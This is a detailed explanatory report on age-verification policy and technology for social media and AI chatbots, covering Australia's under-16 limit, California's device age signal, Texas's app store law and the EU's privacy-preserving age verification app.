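However, face estimation is less reliable near an age limit. The trial's report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side, according to Biometric Update. For a limit of 16, this zone runs from about 13 to 19, which includes most of the teenagers the law is about. A service that wants to be sure a user is over 16 has to accept only faces that look at least 18 or 19 and ask everyone else for better proof, including users who are 16 or 17. For chatbots, where the limit is 18, a face would have to look about 21.

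Independent tests by the US agency NIST found an average error of 3.1 years across six systems, which is about as wide as the grey zone. The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) concentrated on face estimation because the clearest evidence of data problems concerned the face images that developers need to train and test these systems.

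The trial's results by ethnic group are disputed. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* reported as a headline finding that systems performed broadly consistently across groups, including Indigenous people. The more detailed *Part D* reported that some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults and female-presenting users near the thresholds, and that Indigenous people were under-represented. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

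These findings can be reconciled if errors are similar across groups on average and differ mainly near the age limit, which is where they matter. Children in the affected groups are more likely to pass as old enough, and young adults are more likely to be turned away. The commissioner's guidance tells companies to make their checks work for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and for people with limited access to identity documents. Someone in both groups would find it harder to correct a mistake by the software.

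The trial team also found companies keeping more data than they needed. Some were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, Biometric Update reported from the preliminary findings. They were apparently preparing for demands that no regulator had yet made. The commissioner has since said that it won't ask for information that identifies users, which removes one reason for keeping it. The theft of Discord's ID photos shows the risk of storing such information.

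### What happened to children's accounts

Platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. By the start of March 2026 they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). These are totals of accounts, so a child with several may be counted more than once, and some of the accounts were inactive.

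Surveys give a better idea of how many children the limit affected. The regulator, eSafety, first surveyed 898 parents in January and February. eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab are also following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and eSafety published the first results in July.

| Measure | Before the limit | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who said their child, aged 8 to 15, had an account | 49.7% | 31.3% |
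| Children who said they had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said they used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The children's figures after the limit come from a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. Children's answers suggest that the limit reduced account-holding by a fifth, while parents' answers suggest a reduction of more than a third. The parents' survey was earlier and included younger children, which may explain some of the gap. Parents may also not know about some accounts. The longer study found that parents had become less aware of social media use by girls and by children aged 10 to 12, so some children may have kept their accounts and stopped mentioning them.

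Other surveys look worse for the policy. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that the research company Pureprofile found 78% of under-16s still had access. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports a university study in which more than 85% still used restricted platforms, some through alternative or shared accounts. Usage figures can mislead, though, because the law allows children to watch without an account.

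The limit did have some effect. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported statistically significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Reducing that feeling was one aim of applying the rule to all their friends at once. Complaints to the regulator about cyberbullying hardly changed in the first two months of 2026.

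### Why so many children kept their accounts

Children most often still had accounts because platforms had not checked their age. Of the parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Many platforms checked users who tried to change a stated age but not new users who entered an older one. Some had no system for spotting likely children from their behaviour, and others had systems that took months to flag an account. Pureprofile found that only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age.

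Where checks did happen, platforms often weakened them. The regulator's March report describes at least one company that invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, to avoid locking out older users who had given the wrong age. The company should have expected many 14- and 15-year-olds to pass, because they are in the middle of the grey zone. In Pureprofile's survey, close to half of the children who had taken a face scan said they had passed as over 16.

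Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, when the recommended maximum is five. If a face scan had a 30% chance of wrongly passing a particular 15-year-old, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, after five attempts and 97% after ten. The true figures would be lower because the scan sees the same face each time, but repeated attempts can still make a fairly good check nearly useless. The regulator wants platforms to move users whose age is in doubt to a stronger method, such as a check with a bank.

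Some platforms also made it hard for parents to report a child. They required proof that the person reporting was the parent, such as a lawyer's letter, but asked for less from a parent vouching that a child was 16. Wrongly restricted older users seem to have been a smaller problem. eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over but saw no sign that any platform was blocking them widely.

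The trial tested whether age checks can work, and the first months showed that companies might not use them even when the checks do work. This is partly because the regulator can't win a penalty just by finding children on a platform. It must prove that the platform failed to take reasonable steps. New York's chatbot law avoids much of the argument over reasonable steps because a company may not offer the restricted features until it has determined that the user isn't a minor.

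### Lawsuits against platforms and pressure on AI companies

In March the eSafety commissioner was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by mid-year. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, and in August a Senate committee backed higher penalties and wider powers for the commissioner (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, citing Bloomberg). The responsible minister said the commissioner was using her new powers "to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

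Australia's High Court began hearing challenges to the country's social media age limit in early November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued the limit is necessary to protect developing brains. The chatbot codes are based on older parts of the Online Safety Act, so they would probably stay in force if the court ruled against the social media limit.

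With AI companies the regulator started by asking questions. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and learned that none had meaningful age checks. They relied mainly on what users said about their age. Three of the four didn't direct users to crisis support when a conversation turned to self-harm. eSafety reported what each company did next:

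- Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed chat for under-18s.
- Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether.
- Chai stopped offering free chats and now requires a subscription.
- Nomi promised further age assurance.

The regulator counts all this as progress, and for two of the services it clearly is. But Character.AI had already restricted teenagers in 2025, after American lawsuits, so Australia deserves only part of the credit. Chai's paywall isn't an age check, and a child with access to a parent's card may get past it.

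The same regulator surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. About 8%, an estimated 200,000 children, had used a companion. That is far below the three in four that Robbie Torney reported to the Senate for American teenagers, perhaps because the definitions differ. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned that the line between homework assistants and companions is beginning to blur.

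### Users who go elsewhere

An age check can fail even if it judges every face correctly, because people can switch to a service without one. American researchers found that after Louisiana and other states required age checks on pornography sites, some users turned to VPNs, which hide a person's location, and others moved to sites that ignored the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). In the month after Britain's checks began, the number of British visitors to sites that didn't comply rose sharply. Some minors may have seen more extreme material than before.

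Most visitors to pornography sites are presumably adults, however, and an adult who uses a VPN to avoid showing a face or an ID is protecting their privacy. A rise in VPN use therefore can't show how many children evaded the check, but it does show what companies lose by complying. Biometric Update reported that Aylo, which owns Pornhub, chose to offer only "safe for work" material on its free Australian services instead of checking ages there.

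Pureprofile found that Australian children have also switched to YouTube Kids and to Discord, which is not among the ten platforms the regulator first examined. They don't seem to have moved to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator's study found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. This is reassuring but not a strong test, since most of the children still had social media.

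Evidence from social media and pornography is hard to apply to chatbots, which differ from both. A social network is only worth joining if friends are there, so children have a reason to stay on the big platforms rather than move to a small, unregulated one. Children can use an AI companion without their friends, so a child who loses access to one can start with another the same evening, although they would lose a character that remembered them.

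Pornography laws, such as the Texas one with its one-third threshold, are written for sites with a stock of material that somebody can classify. A chatbot has no such stock because it writes each reply when asked. Australia's codes handle this better because they consider how likely a service is to generate the material. But a provider can misjudge that likelihood, and users will keep looking for prompts that defeat its filters.

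Children can also run some AI models on their own computers, where no company checks their age, and those models are improving. The same researchers worry that strict checks would push children towards the overseas services and local models with the fewest safeguards. This worry is reasonable for teenagers who want explicit material, but it applies much less to children who want help with homework. Under the Australian codes, a well-filtered general chatbot can stay open to everyone, so a child who only needs help with algebra has little reason to switch.

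Trying to close these gaps also reduces adults' privacy. The commissioner expects companies to detect VPNs and suggests doing so by tracking signals from the user's device and behaviour. An adult who uses a VPN to keep their location private would then look suspicious and might have to prove their age.

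## California's age signal from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moves the age question from the app to the device. When somebody sets up an account, the operating system (the basic software of a phone or computer, such as Apple's iOS or Google's Android) will ask for the age of the device's main user, without requiring a document. Apps will receive an age signal that gives the user's age bracket but no birth date or name.

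Governor Gavin Newsom signed the original bill, AB 1043, on 13 October 2025. Its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, then wrote AB 1856, which amended the Act before it took effect. Newsom signed AB 1856 on 10 September 2026.

### What the device asks and what apps receive

Under the amended text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the person who sets up the account must be an adult, or the parent or guardian of a child who will use the device. That person enters the birth date or age of the "primary user", and the operating system converts it into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.

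Every app developer, even the developer of a weather app, must request the user's age bracket when someone downloads and launches the app. Developers may not ask for more information than they need, or share the signal for purposes the Act doesn't require. The operating system's maker keeps the birth date.

The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the Act as "signaling infrastructure" that lets developers comply with other state laws that depend on age. The Act itself doesn't stop a 15-year-old from using any app. An earlier version contained parental controls, but the Senate removed them.

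For devices set up before 2027, companies have until 1 July 2027 to offer a way to state an age. They must allow the account holder to answer, whereas on new devices they must require an answer. A phone that a child already owns may therefore never send a signal unless a parent enters an age in the settings.

### How a signal becomes knowledge

Under COPPA, a general-audience company can avoid having actual knowledge that a user is a child by not asking for ages. California requires the app to request an age signal, and treats the developer as knowing what the signal shows even if the developer ignores it. A state can't define what counts as knowledge under a federal law, but a chatbot company that has received an "under 13" signal would find it hard to convince the FTC that it didn't know the user was under 13.

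The signal can also free a company from a restriction. An analysis by the California Legislature cites a state law that bars addictive feeds unless the operator has a parent's consent or actually knows that the user isn't a minor. An "18 or over" signal appears to supply that knowledge without any check of the adult's age.

Developers must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless they have "clear and convincing information" that it is wrong. The Act gives the example of the age a parent enters for a child's profile on a family account. A child repeatedly telling a chatbot that they are 13, as Common Sense Media's testers did, might also count. An estimate from OpenAI's age prediction seems less likely to count, given how often such estimates are wrong. The Act punishes companies for disregarding information they have but not for failing to look for it, so a company that never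 analyses its users' conversations takes no extra risk.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for a wrong signal.

### What Apple and Google have built

Apple's tool is the Declared Age Range API (an API lets one program request information from another). It gives an app the user's age category and the kind of method used to establish it, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*. Biometric Update reported that Apple has since added signals that show the developer whether age rules apply to the user and whether the user must share their age range.

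Google's equivalent, the Play Age Signals API, uses the same four brackets as California by default. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists four grades of evidence:

| Grade | Where the age came from |
|---|---|
| A | The user stated it, and Google may or may not have confirmed it |
| B | A parent or guardian manages it |
| C | A credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID |
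| D | A government ID combined with a selfie, or a digital ID |

Google reports grades C and D only where the law requires verification, as in Texas. Elsewhere, an adult who proved their age with a digital ID gets the same grade as a teenager who entered a false birth year.

Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that Google would extend the tool from Brazil to Australia and Canada in August, and to all users later in the year. Parents decide whether to share a child's age range through Family Link, Google's parental control app, and sharing is off by default. Google will presumably have to change that for Californians, because the Act requires the operating system to answer a developer's request.

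Google's *Play Age Signals overview* forbids developers to use the signal for advertising, profiling or analytics, and Google can remove apps that break the rule. But if an app checks the user's age bracket every day and it changes from "13 to 15" to "16 or 17", the developer can work out the user's exact birth date, unless the operating system delays the change. Adults don't have this problem because their bracket no longer changes.

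### Texas requires proof

Texas uses the same four age groups as California, but its App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify every user's age by "commercially reasonable methods" and link a minor's account to a parent's, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. Minors in Texas also need a parent's permission for each download or in-app purchase, whereas a 15-year-old in California can install a chatbot for algebra without asking, unless a parent has turned on the phone's own controls.

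So far the companies have applied the Texas rules to new accounts. Apple requires adults who opened an account in Texas on or after 4 June 2026 to confirm that they are at least 18 before using certain services. For minors, it turns on purchase approval and parents can't turn it off. A parent who trusts a 17-year-old to choose their own apps must still approve each one, even though the law is meant to give parents more control. A developer reported in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer site, that some Texas users could still decline to share their age range.

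Texas's app age verification law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked it because it likely violated the First Amendment. He compared it to requiring "every bookstore to verify the age of every customer at the door" (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, let Texas enforce the law while it considers the state's appeal. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), two of the three judges reasoned that the law regulates commercial transactions, since users "pay" for free apps with their data. That would subject it to a weaker constitutional test than the one Pitman applied. The third judge agreed only with the result. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had sued, asked the Supreme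 Court to intervene, but the justices declined on 6 July without comment.

The appeals court heard arguments on 4 August. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall, and seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. No ruling appears to have followed, so Texas can still enforce the law. California's Act would probably be easier to defend, because it requires neither proof of age nor a parent's permission.

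### One family, three devices

Suppose the 40-year-old and the 15-year-old from earlier examples are parent and child in California. In January 2027 the parent sets up a new phone for the child and enters the child's real age. The parent also sets up a tablet for both of them to use, but enters the parent's own age. The family also has an old laptop. What a chatbot company learns depends on how the child opens the chatbot.

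| Where the child opens the chatbot | Signal the company receives | How it must treat the child |
|---|---|---|
| App on the child's phone | 13 to 15 | As 13 to 15 |
| Website, signed in to the account used in the app | None | As 13 to 15, because it already knows |
| App on the shared tablet, without the child's account | 18 or over | As an adult |
| Website on the laptop, without signing in | None | The Act doesn't say |

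The Act was written with phones in mind. When a child moves from the phone to a company's website and logs in to their account, the Act still treats the company as knowing the child's age.

The Act also covers a *new* account that the child creates in the phone's browser. But the browser provides no age signal, so the company would have to recognise the phone in some other way, which could mean tracking it. The good-faith defence, which takes account of technical limitations, would probably protect a company that didn't try.

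The Act requires an age signal only for a device's primary user. If a shared tablet is registered to a 40-year-old parent, the signal describes the parent even when their child is using it. The Act says that companies aren't liable under it when somebody else uses a shared device, but if the child signs in to their own account, the company already has good evidence that the user isn't the parent. If the tablet is registered to the child instead, the parent gets a teenager's chatbot on it. Some companies may reduce these mistakes by attaching an age to each person's account on the device.

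The largest gap is on laptops, because the duty to request a signal starts when someone downloads an app. A child who opens ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser without an account therefore doesn't trigger a request. A spring draft of AB 1856 would have created a parallel signal for browsers and for websites that the law already required to check ages, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026). EFF warned in May that the bill would make all browsers and websites collect ages. Lawmakers dropped those duties before the final vote, according to the successive versions recorded by CalMatters (2026).

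An AI assistant that comes as part of the operating system may not have to request an age signal either, because the Act doesn't count software components as apps unless an app store offers them separately.

### The case for asking the parent

The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025) called the design "scalable" and "privacy-first". The second claim is well founded, because California's system doesn't create a store of selfies and licences. A thief who broke into a chatbot company would learn from the age signal only that a user was 18 or over, which is true of most of its users. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* places the Act in a trend away from checks on individual sites. The theft from Discord had exposed the dangers of those checks.

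A parent who answers honestly also gives the child's exact age, while face estimation can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from an 18-year-old. An 18-year-old without a driving licence would struggle to prove their age to Persona, but can simply state it under California's system.

The parent enters the child's age once, during a set-up they may be doing for the child anyway. At present, parents have to find the controls in each app, and on ChatGPT a teenager can unlink a parent at any time. But the Act doesn't say who may change the age later, so whether a child can edit it will depend on what Apple, Google and others build.

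### Ages that nobody checks

A 15-year-old who buys a second-hand phone can set it up alone and enter an adult's birth date. The Act reserves that step for adults and parents but has no means of enforcing this, so the age is still self-declared. The false date also goes to every app on the phone, so the child no longer has to lie to each one.

Parents have reasons to lie too. A parent who wants an 11-year-old to have a messaging app with a minimum age of 13 may enter a false birth year, perhaps without realising that every chatbot on the phone will then treat the child as a teenager.

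Supporters can reply that the Act should be compared with a sign-up page that the child fills in alone. Adults probably set up most nine-year-olds' phones, so the Act should be an improvement for young children. It will do less for 16-year-olds, who are more likely to set up their own phones. Nobody can measure either effect until the system starts.

A false signal may also protect the company. If a 14-year-old's phone signals that the user is 18 or over, the developer can point out that state law required it to rely on that signal, much as a website may rely on a false birth year under FTC guidance. The rule about clear and convincing information limits this defence only for companies that come across such information.

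One answer is to trust the signal only when it reports a minor. Few adults would claim to be 14, but "18 or over" is weak evidence that the user is an adult. New York already accepts a user's word that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. A chatbot company could restrict every user whose device reports a minor, but it would still need another check before giving New Yorkers the features that state law reserves for adults.

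### Adults, free software and two gatekeepers

The original Act defined a "user" as a child, which left it unclear whether adults had to state an age for their own devices. AB 1856 deleted that definition, so an adult setting up their own new phone must state an age. EFF argues that sorting users by age harms their speech, privacy and security. The immediate burden on adults is small, since they can enter an age instead of a birth date and nobody will check it. The more serious worry is that broader or stricter requirements will follow. Within months of passing the Act, lawmakers were considering extending it to browsers, and Texas shows that a state can use the same age brackets and require proof of age.

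Children give up more privacy than adults do. Every developer whose app they download is told that the user is a child, including developers who have no use for the information and might misuse it. The Act's limits on sharing and Google's ban on advertising use should deter established companies, but an unscrupulous developer would still have a list of children's accounts.

The Act's design works poorly for free operating systems such as Linux, because volunteers maintain many versions and anyone may copy one and remove the age question. After protests, AB 1856 exempted anybody who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it. Tom's Hardware reported that SteamOS, a Linux system for playing games, might still fall under the Act because it comes with the Steam store, which isn't open source. The exemption leaves another gap for children who know how to install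 Linux, but few do. Read literally, it could also excuse any company that distributes an open-source app, including Google, though a court would be unlikely to accept that.

The last objection concerns the power of Apple and Google. *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Texas as turning the two companies into the internet's "age gate". California's law gives them a lighter task but the same position between users and apps. Google competes with many of those apps through Gemini, and its terms for the signal allow it to change the rules at any time with notice.

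The Act tries to limit that power. Apple and Google must treat their own apps at least as strictly as other companies' apps, and may not use data they collect from other companies under the Act to compete against those companies. Both firms had great power over phones before the Act, and many of their customers had already given them a birth date. A chatbot company that distrusts them can still offer a website, which for now receives no age signal.

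## The European Union's age verification app

California's age signal reveals little about a person, but nobody checks whether it is accurate. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designed an app that is meant to reveal just as little while relying on an official check. People prove their age once to an organisation that checks their identity. Their phone can then show any website that they are over 18 without giving their name or birth date.

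The European Commission released a blueprint in July 2025, and a second version added passports and identity cards as ways to sign up, according to its *Commission releases enhanced second version age verification blueprint*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the app on 15 April 2026 and told online platforms there were "no more excuses", as Bloomberg Government's *EU Unveils Age Verification App as Social Media Bans Gain Steam* (2026) reported. The Commission publishes free, open-source software that governments or companies can turn into their own apps, but doesn't run the app itself.

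### From passport to proof

Suppose the 40-year-old lives in Dublin and wants to use the adult version of a chatbot. The process in the European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* involves an issuer (such as a bank or government service), the person's phone and the chatbot's website.

1. The 40-year-old installs the app and chooses how to prove their age. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution* lists a passport or ID card with a chip, a national electronic ID, an app that already knows them, such as a banking app, or a visit to somewhere like a post office.
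2. The issuer checks their age. If they use a national electronic ID, that system sends the issuer their birth date. If they go in person, they leave with a QR code and a second code, such as a PIN, to enter in the app.
3. The issuer sends the phone a credential, a small file that says "over 18: true" and carries a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. A credential may also cover other age limits, but it may not contain a name, a birth date or anything else about the person.
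4. The chatbot's website asks for proof of age. On the phone, this opens the app. On a laptop, the website shows a QR code for the phone to scan.
5. The 40-year-old unlocks the app with a PIN or fingerprint and approves the request.
6. The website checks the signature against a published list of approved issuers and opens the adult version.

The website can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't find out where the 40-year-old used the credential. With the credential, chatbot companies and age-check vendors also don't have to collect passport photos. OpenAI, by contrast, may receive a user's exact birth date from Persona.

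### What each of them learns

| | Learns | Doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who the person is, and when they asked for or renewed a proof of age | Which websites they visit |
| Phone | Whatever the sign-up method needs, after which the app keeps only the credentials | Any other details from the ID, once sign-up is over |
| Website | Whether the person is over 18, and which issuer signed the credential | Their name, birth date or document |

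The website receives more than the plain yes or no the Commission describes, because to check a credential's signature it has to know which issuer signed it. The issuer's identity may reveal the visitor's country, or even their bank.

The issuer still knows who requested the proof of age. A bank already has its customers' birth dates, so it learns little beyond the fact that a customer wanted the proof. That could be embarrassing while people use the app mainly for pornography and gambling. If chatbots and social media start requiring proof of age too, the bank will be able to infer less from a request.

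The specification is inconsistent about what the issuer receives when someone uses a passport. In one part, the app reads the passport's chip, compares the photo with the user's face and works out the age on the phone, without sending the issuer any personal information. In another, the Commission's ready-made app forwards the passport data to the issuer's server. Doing the work on the phone is better for privacy but easier to cheat, because a teenager can tamper with an app on their own phone but not with the issuer's server.

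### Single-use credentials

A signature is a long number that is different for every credential. If the 40-year-old showed the same credential to a chatbot and a gambling site, the two companies could compare signatures and discover that they had the same visitor. The credential wouldn't reveal a name, but if the visitor had given one to either company, both could learn it. The app therefore needs unlinkability, which means that nobody can trace two uses of a proof of age to the same person.

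The simplest way to keep a user's age checks from being matched with one another is to use each credential only once. The specification recommends that issuers send credentials in batches of 30, with each credential valid for up to three months. Issuers should also make the time of issue less precise, since 30 credentials stamped with the same second would be easy to match.

Thirty credentials in three months is about one every three days. Someone who used a chatbot every day without an account, on a site that checked their age each time, would run out in a month and have to prove their age again. The specification allows websites to avoid this by saving the result in the user's account, but that requires signing in, so it doesn't help people who prefer to stay anonymous.

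Single-use credentials also don't protect the user if a website and an issuer cooperate. The website has a signature that the issuer made, so if the issuer kept a record of which signatures it gave to whom, the two can work out who visited. The specification doesn't require issuers to keep this record, but users can't tell whether one does. A government that runs the issuer might also be able to order a website to hand over its logs.

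### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because the website never receives the credential. It is a cryptographic way to prove a statement, such as "over 18", without revealing anything else. The method can be demonstrated with small numbers.

Suppose the issuer gives every adult's phone the same secret number, 7. It also publishes 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying each possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer can do this.

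To prove that it knows the secret, the phone picks a random number, say 4, and keeps it to itself. It sends the website the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 23, which is 16. The website replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3. The phone multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number, which makes 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. It then sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (Dividing by 11 is safe because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)

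The website now compares 2³ with 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, so the proof passes. They match because 16 is 2⁴ and 13 is the remainder of 2⁷, so 16 × 13³ leaves the same remainder as 2²⁵, and so does 2³. The website has checked the secret without learning it, because it doesn't know the random 4 that the phone added. A phone without the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, so it would fail ten times out of 11. Real systems allow so many challenges that guessing would almost never work.

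On the next visit the phone picks a different random number:

| | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's random number, kept secret | 4 | 9 |
| Phone sends | 16 | 6 |
| Website's challenge | 3 | 2 |
| Phone's reply | 3 | 1 |
| Website's check | 2³ and 16 × 13³ both leave 8 | 2¹ and 6 × 13² both leave 2 |

Two websites that compared these numbers couldn't tell whether they had seen one adult twice or two different adults.

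A real system can't give every adult the same secret, because one of them could publish it and let every child in. The Commission has chosen a method that Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat published in 2024, in which each phone keeps its own signed credential. The phone proves that the credential was signed by an approved issuer, contains "over 18: true", hasn't expired, and belongs to a key stored on that phone. The website can check all this without receiving the signature, so it can't compare signatures with another website or give one to the issuer. Issuers don't have to change anything, because the phone builds the proof from an ordinary credential.

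### What the app uses now

The specification for the European Union's age verification app lists zero-knowledge proofs as an experimental feature for a later version. It says apps and websites *should* support them, while the ordinary way of showing a credential is compulsory. The European Commission's public statements make the proofs sound like a standard feature. The *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, its portal for developers, states that the solution makes use of them, and its page for the public calls them a "golden standard in privacy protection".

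Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reported that zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android phones but unfinished on iPhones, so Apple users would get batches of single-use credentials. Even Android phones fall back on an ordinary credential if the website can't handle zero-knowledge proofs. A user in 2026 should therefore assume the weaker protection, which stops websites from linking the user's visits unless the issuer helps them.

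### The rollout in 2026

The Commission has recommended, but not required, that every EU country offer an app. It asked governments to submit plans by 30 June 2026 and have at least one approved solution available by 31 December, according to Inside Privacy. Seven front-runners (Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain) are working with the Commission, which expects the app to be available across the EU by the end of the year. In September, a Reuters explainer quoted in Slashdot's *To Enforce Its Proposed Social Media Ban for 450 Million Pre-Teens* (2026) still described them as pilot countries.

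The app is a stopgap until EU countries offer digital identity wallets, which are due by the end of 2026. The wallets will hold a wider range of official documents on a phone and include the same proof of age. Until people have either the app or a wallet, a website that relied on the app alone would turn most adults away. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* points out that the app reaches only people who download it, set it up and use it when asked.

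### Whether AI services have to use it

No EU law yet requires chatbot companies to ask for the app. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, doesn't mention a minimum age in its articles, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*. In guidelines based on that law, the European Commission says that high-risk platforms such as pornography and gambling sites should verify age, as its recommendation explains. For chatbots built into other platforms, the Commission asks for safeguards in the guidelines.

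The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, the act would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the identity wallets as the long-term method. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that social media companies couldn't offer accounts to children under 13, and that those aged 13 or 14 could have only a "mini account" under a parent's account, limited to an hour a day. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

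For AI, the proposal mainly restricts chatbot design. Providers of companion and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). They also couldn't reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. New York's similar rule has no safety exception.

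In a 2025 resolution, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions unless parents agree, according to its *New EU measures needed to make online services*. Much as New York's law does, the Commission's design rules let companies choose between making the chatbot suitable for everyone and checking ages.

A company that wants to identify adults can use the over-18 credential and treat anyone who doesn't show one as a minor. The social media limits are harder to check, since a 15-year-old would have to prove they are at least 15. The app can handle other ages, but the specification says countries would first have to confirm that their sign-up methods work for people of those ages.

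### Security depends on each country's version

The Commission's software leaves out several of the protections that make the check reliable, and whoever builds a national app has to add them. The specification lists the missing parts:

- a service that checks whether a passport or ID card is genuine
- a test that the person holding the phone is real and matches the passport photo
- checks that nobody has modified the app or the phone's operating system.

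Without the face match, a 15-year-old could use a parent's passport to sign up on their own phone. Someone could also alter the app to report a false age if the checks on it were missing, which matters most where the phone works out the age by itself. A careful developer can prevent both, but the specification only says that countries "may" add face matching to the ready-made app. It also requires issuers to be reasonably sure of a person's identity, which should rule out the laxest versions.

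The app also has no way to cancel a credential, because adding one would have made the app more complicated and slowed its adoption. If an issuer discovers that it approved a child, the credentials it has already sent stay valid for up to three months.

In a notice, the European Commission says it has asked governments to arrange independent security checks of the apps. It plans to publish a list of providers that meet its standards and says it will work with Apple and Google to remove fake apps. The code for the Commission's version is public, so anyone can look for flaws in it, but this doesn't help find flaws in anything a government or contractor adds later.

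### Lent phones and missing phones

A proof of age shows that the phone belongs to an adult, but not that an adult is holding it. The app must ask for a PIN or something similar before it sends a proof, so a child can't send one just by picking up an unlocked phone. A child can still send one if they know the PIN or a parent approves the request. According to the specification, it can't deal with every risk of sharing a phone.

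An adult can also help a child pass an age check on a laptop by scanning the QR code on its screen. Under the specification, the phone and the laptop should be close together, which makes it harder to do this for strangers over the internet but doesn't stop an older brother in the same room.

Strong privacy makes this kind of cheating harder to detect. If websites can't link two proofs to the same person, they can't tell that one phone has supplied proofs for 200 teenagers. Single-use credentials limit an adult to 30 proofs per batch, but with zero-knowledge proofs a phone can generate any number from one credential unless the designers add a limit. The weaker detection seems acceptable, because an adult who wanted to help a child could just as easily log in for them.

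People without a suitable phone can't use the app. *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS*, published by the French site Developpez.com, objects that the app requires everyone to own an Android or Apple phone and makes a European public service dependent on American companies. The specification includes alternatives for people without identity documents, such as help from a human, but the credential is still stored on a phone or tablet. According to the specification, later versions may consider other ways to store it.

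### Does cryptography solve the privacy problem?

The app deals best with two of the privacy problems that the Discord theft illustrates. No website holds ID photos that could be stolen, and the proof itself doesn't link an account to a legal name. The app does little for people who can't get a credential.

But the cryptography protects only the proof. If the 40-year-old pays by card, the chatbot company still learns their name. Even if they have no account, the company sees their network address, which an internet provider can usually trace to a household, and may recognise their browser from earlier visits. A zero-knowledge proof would only stop the age check from making them easier to identify.

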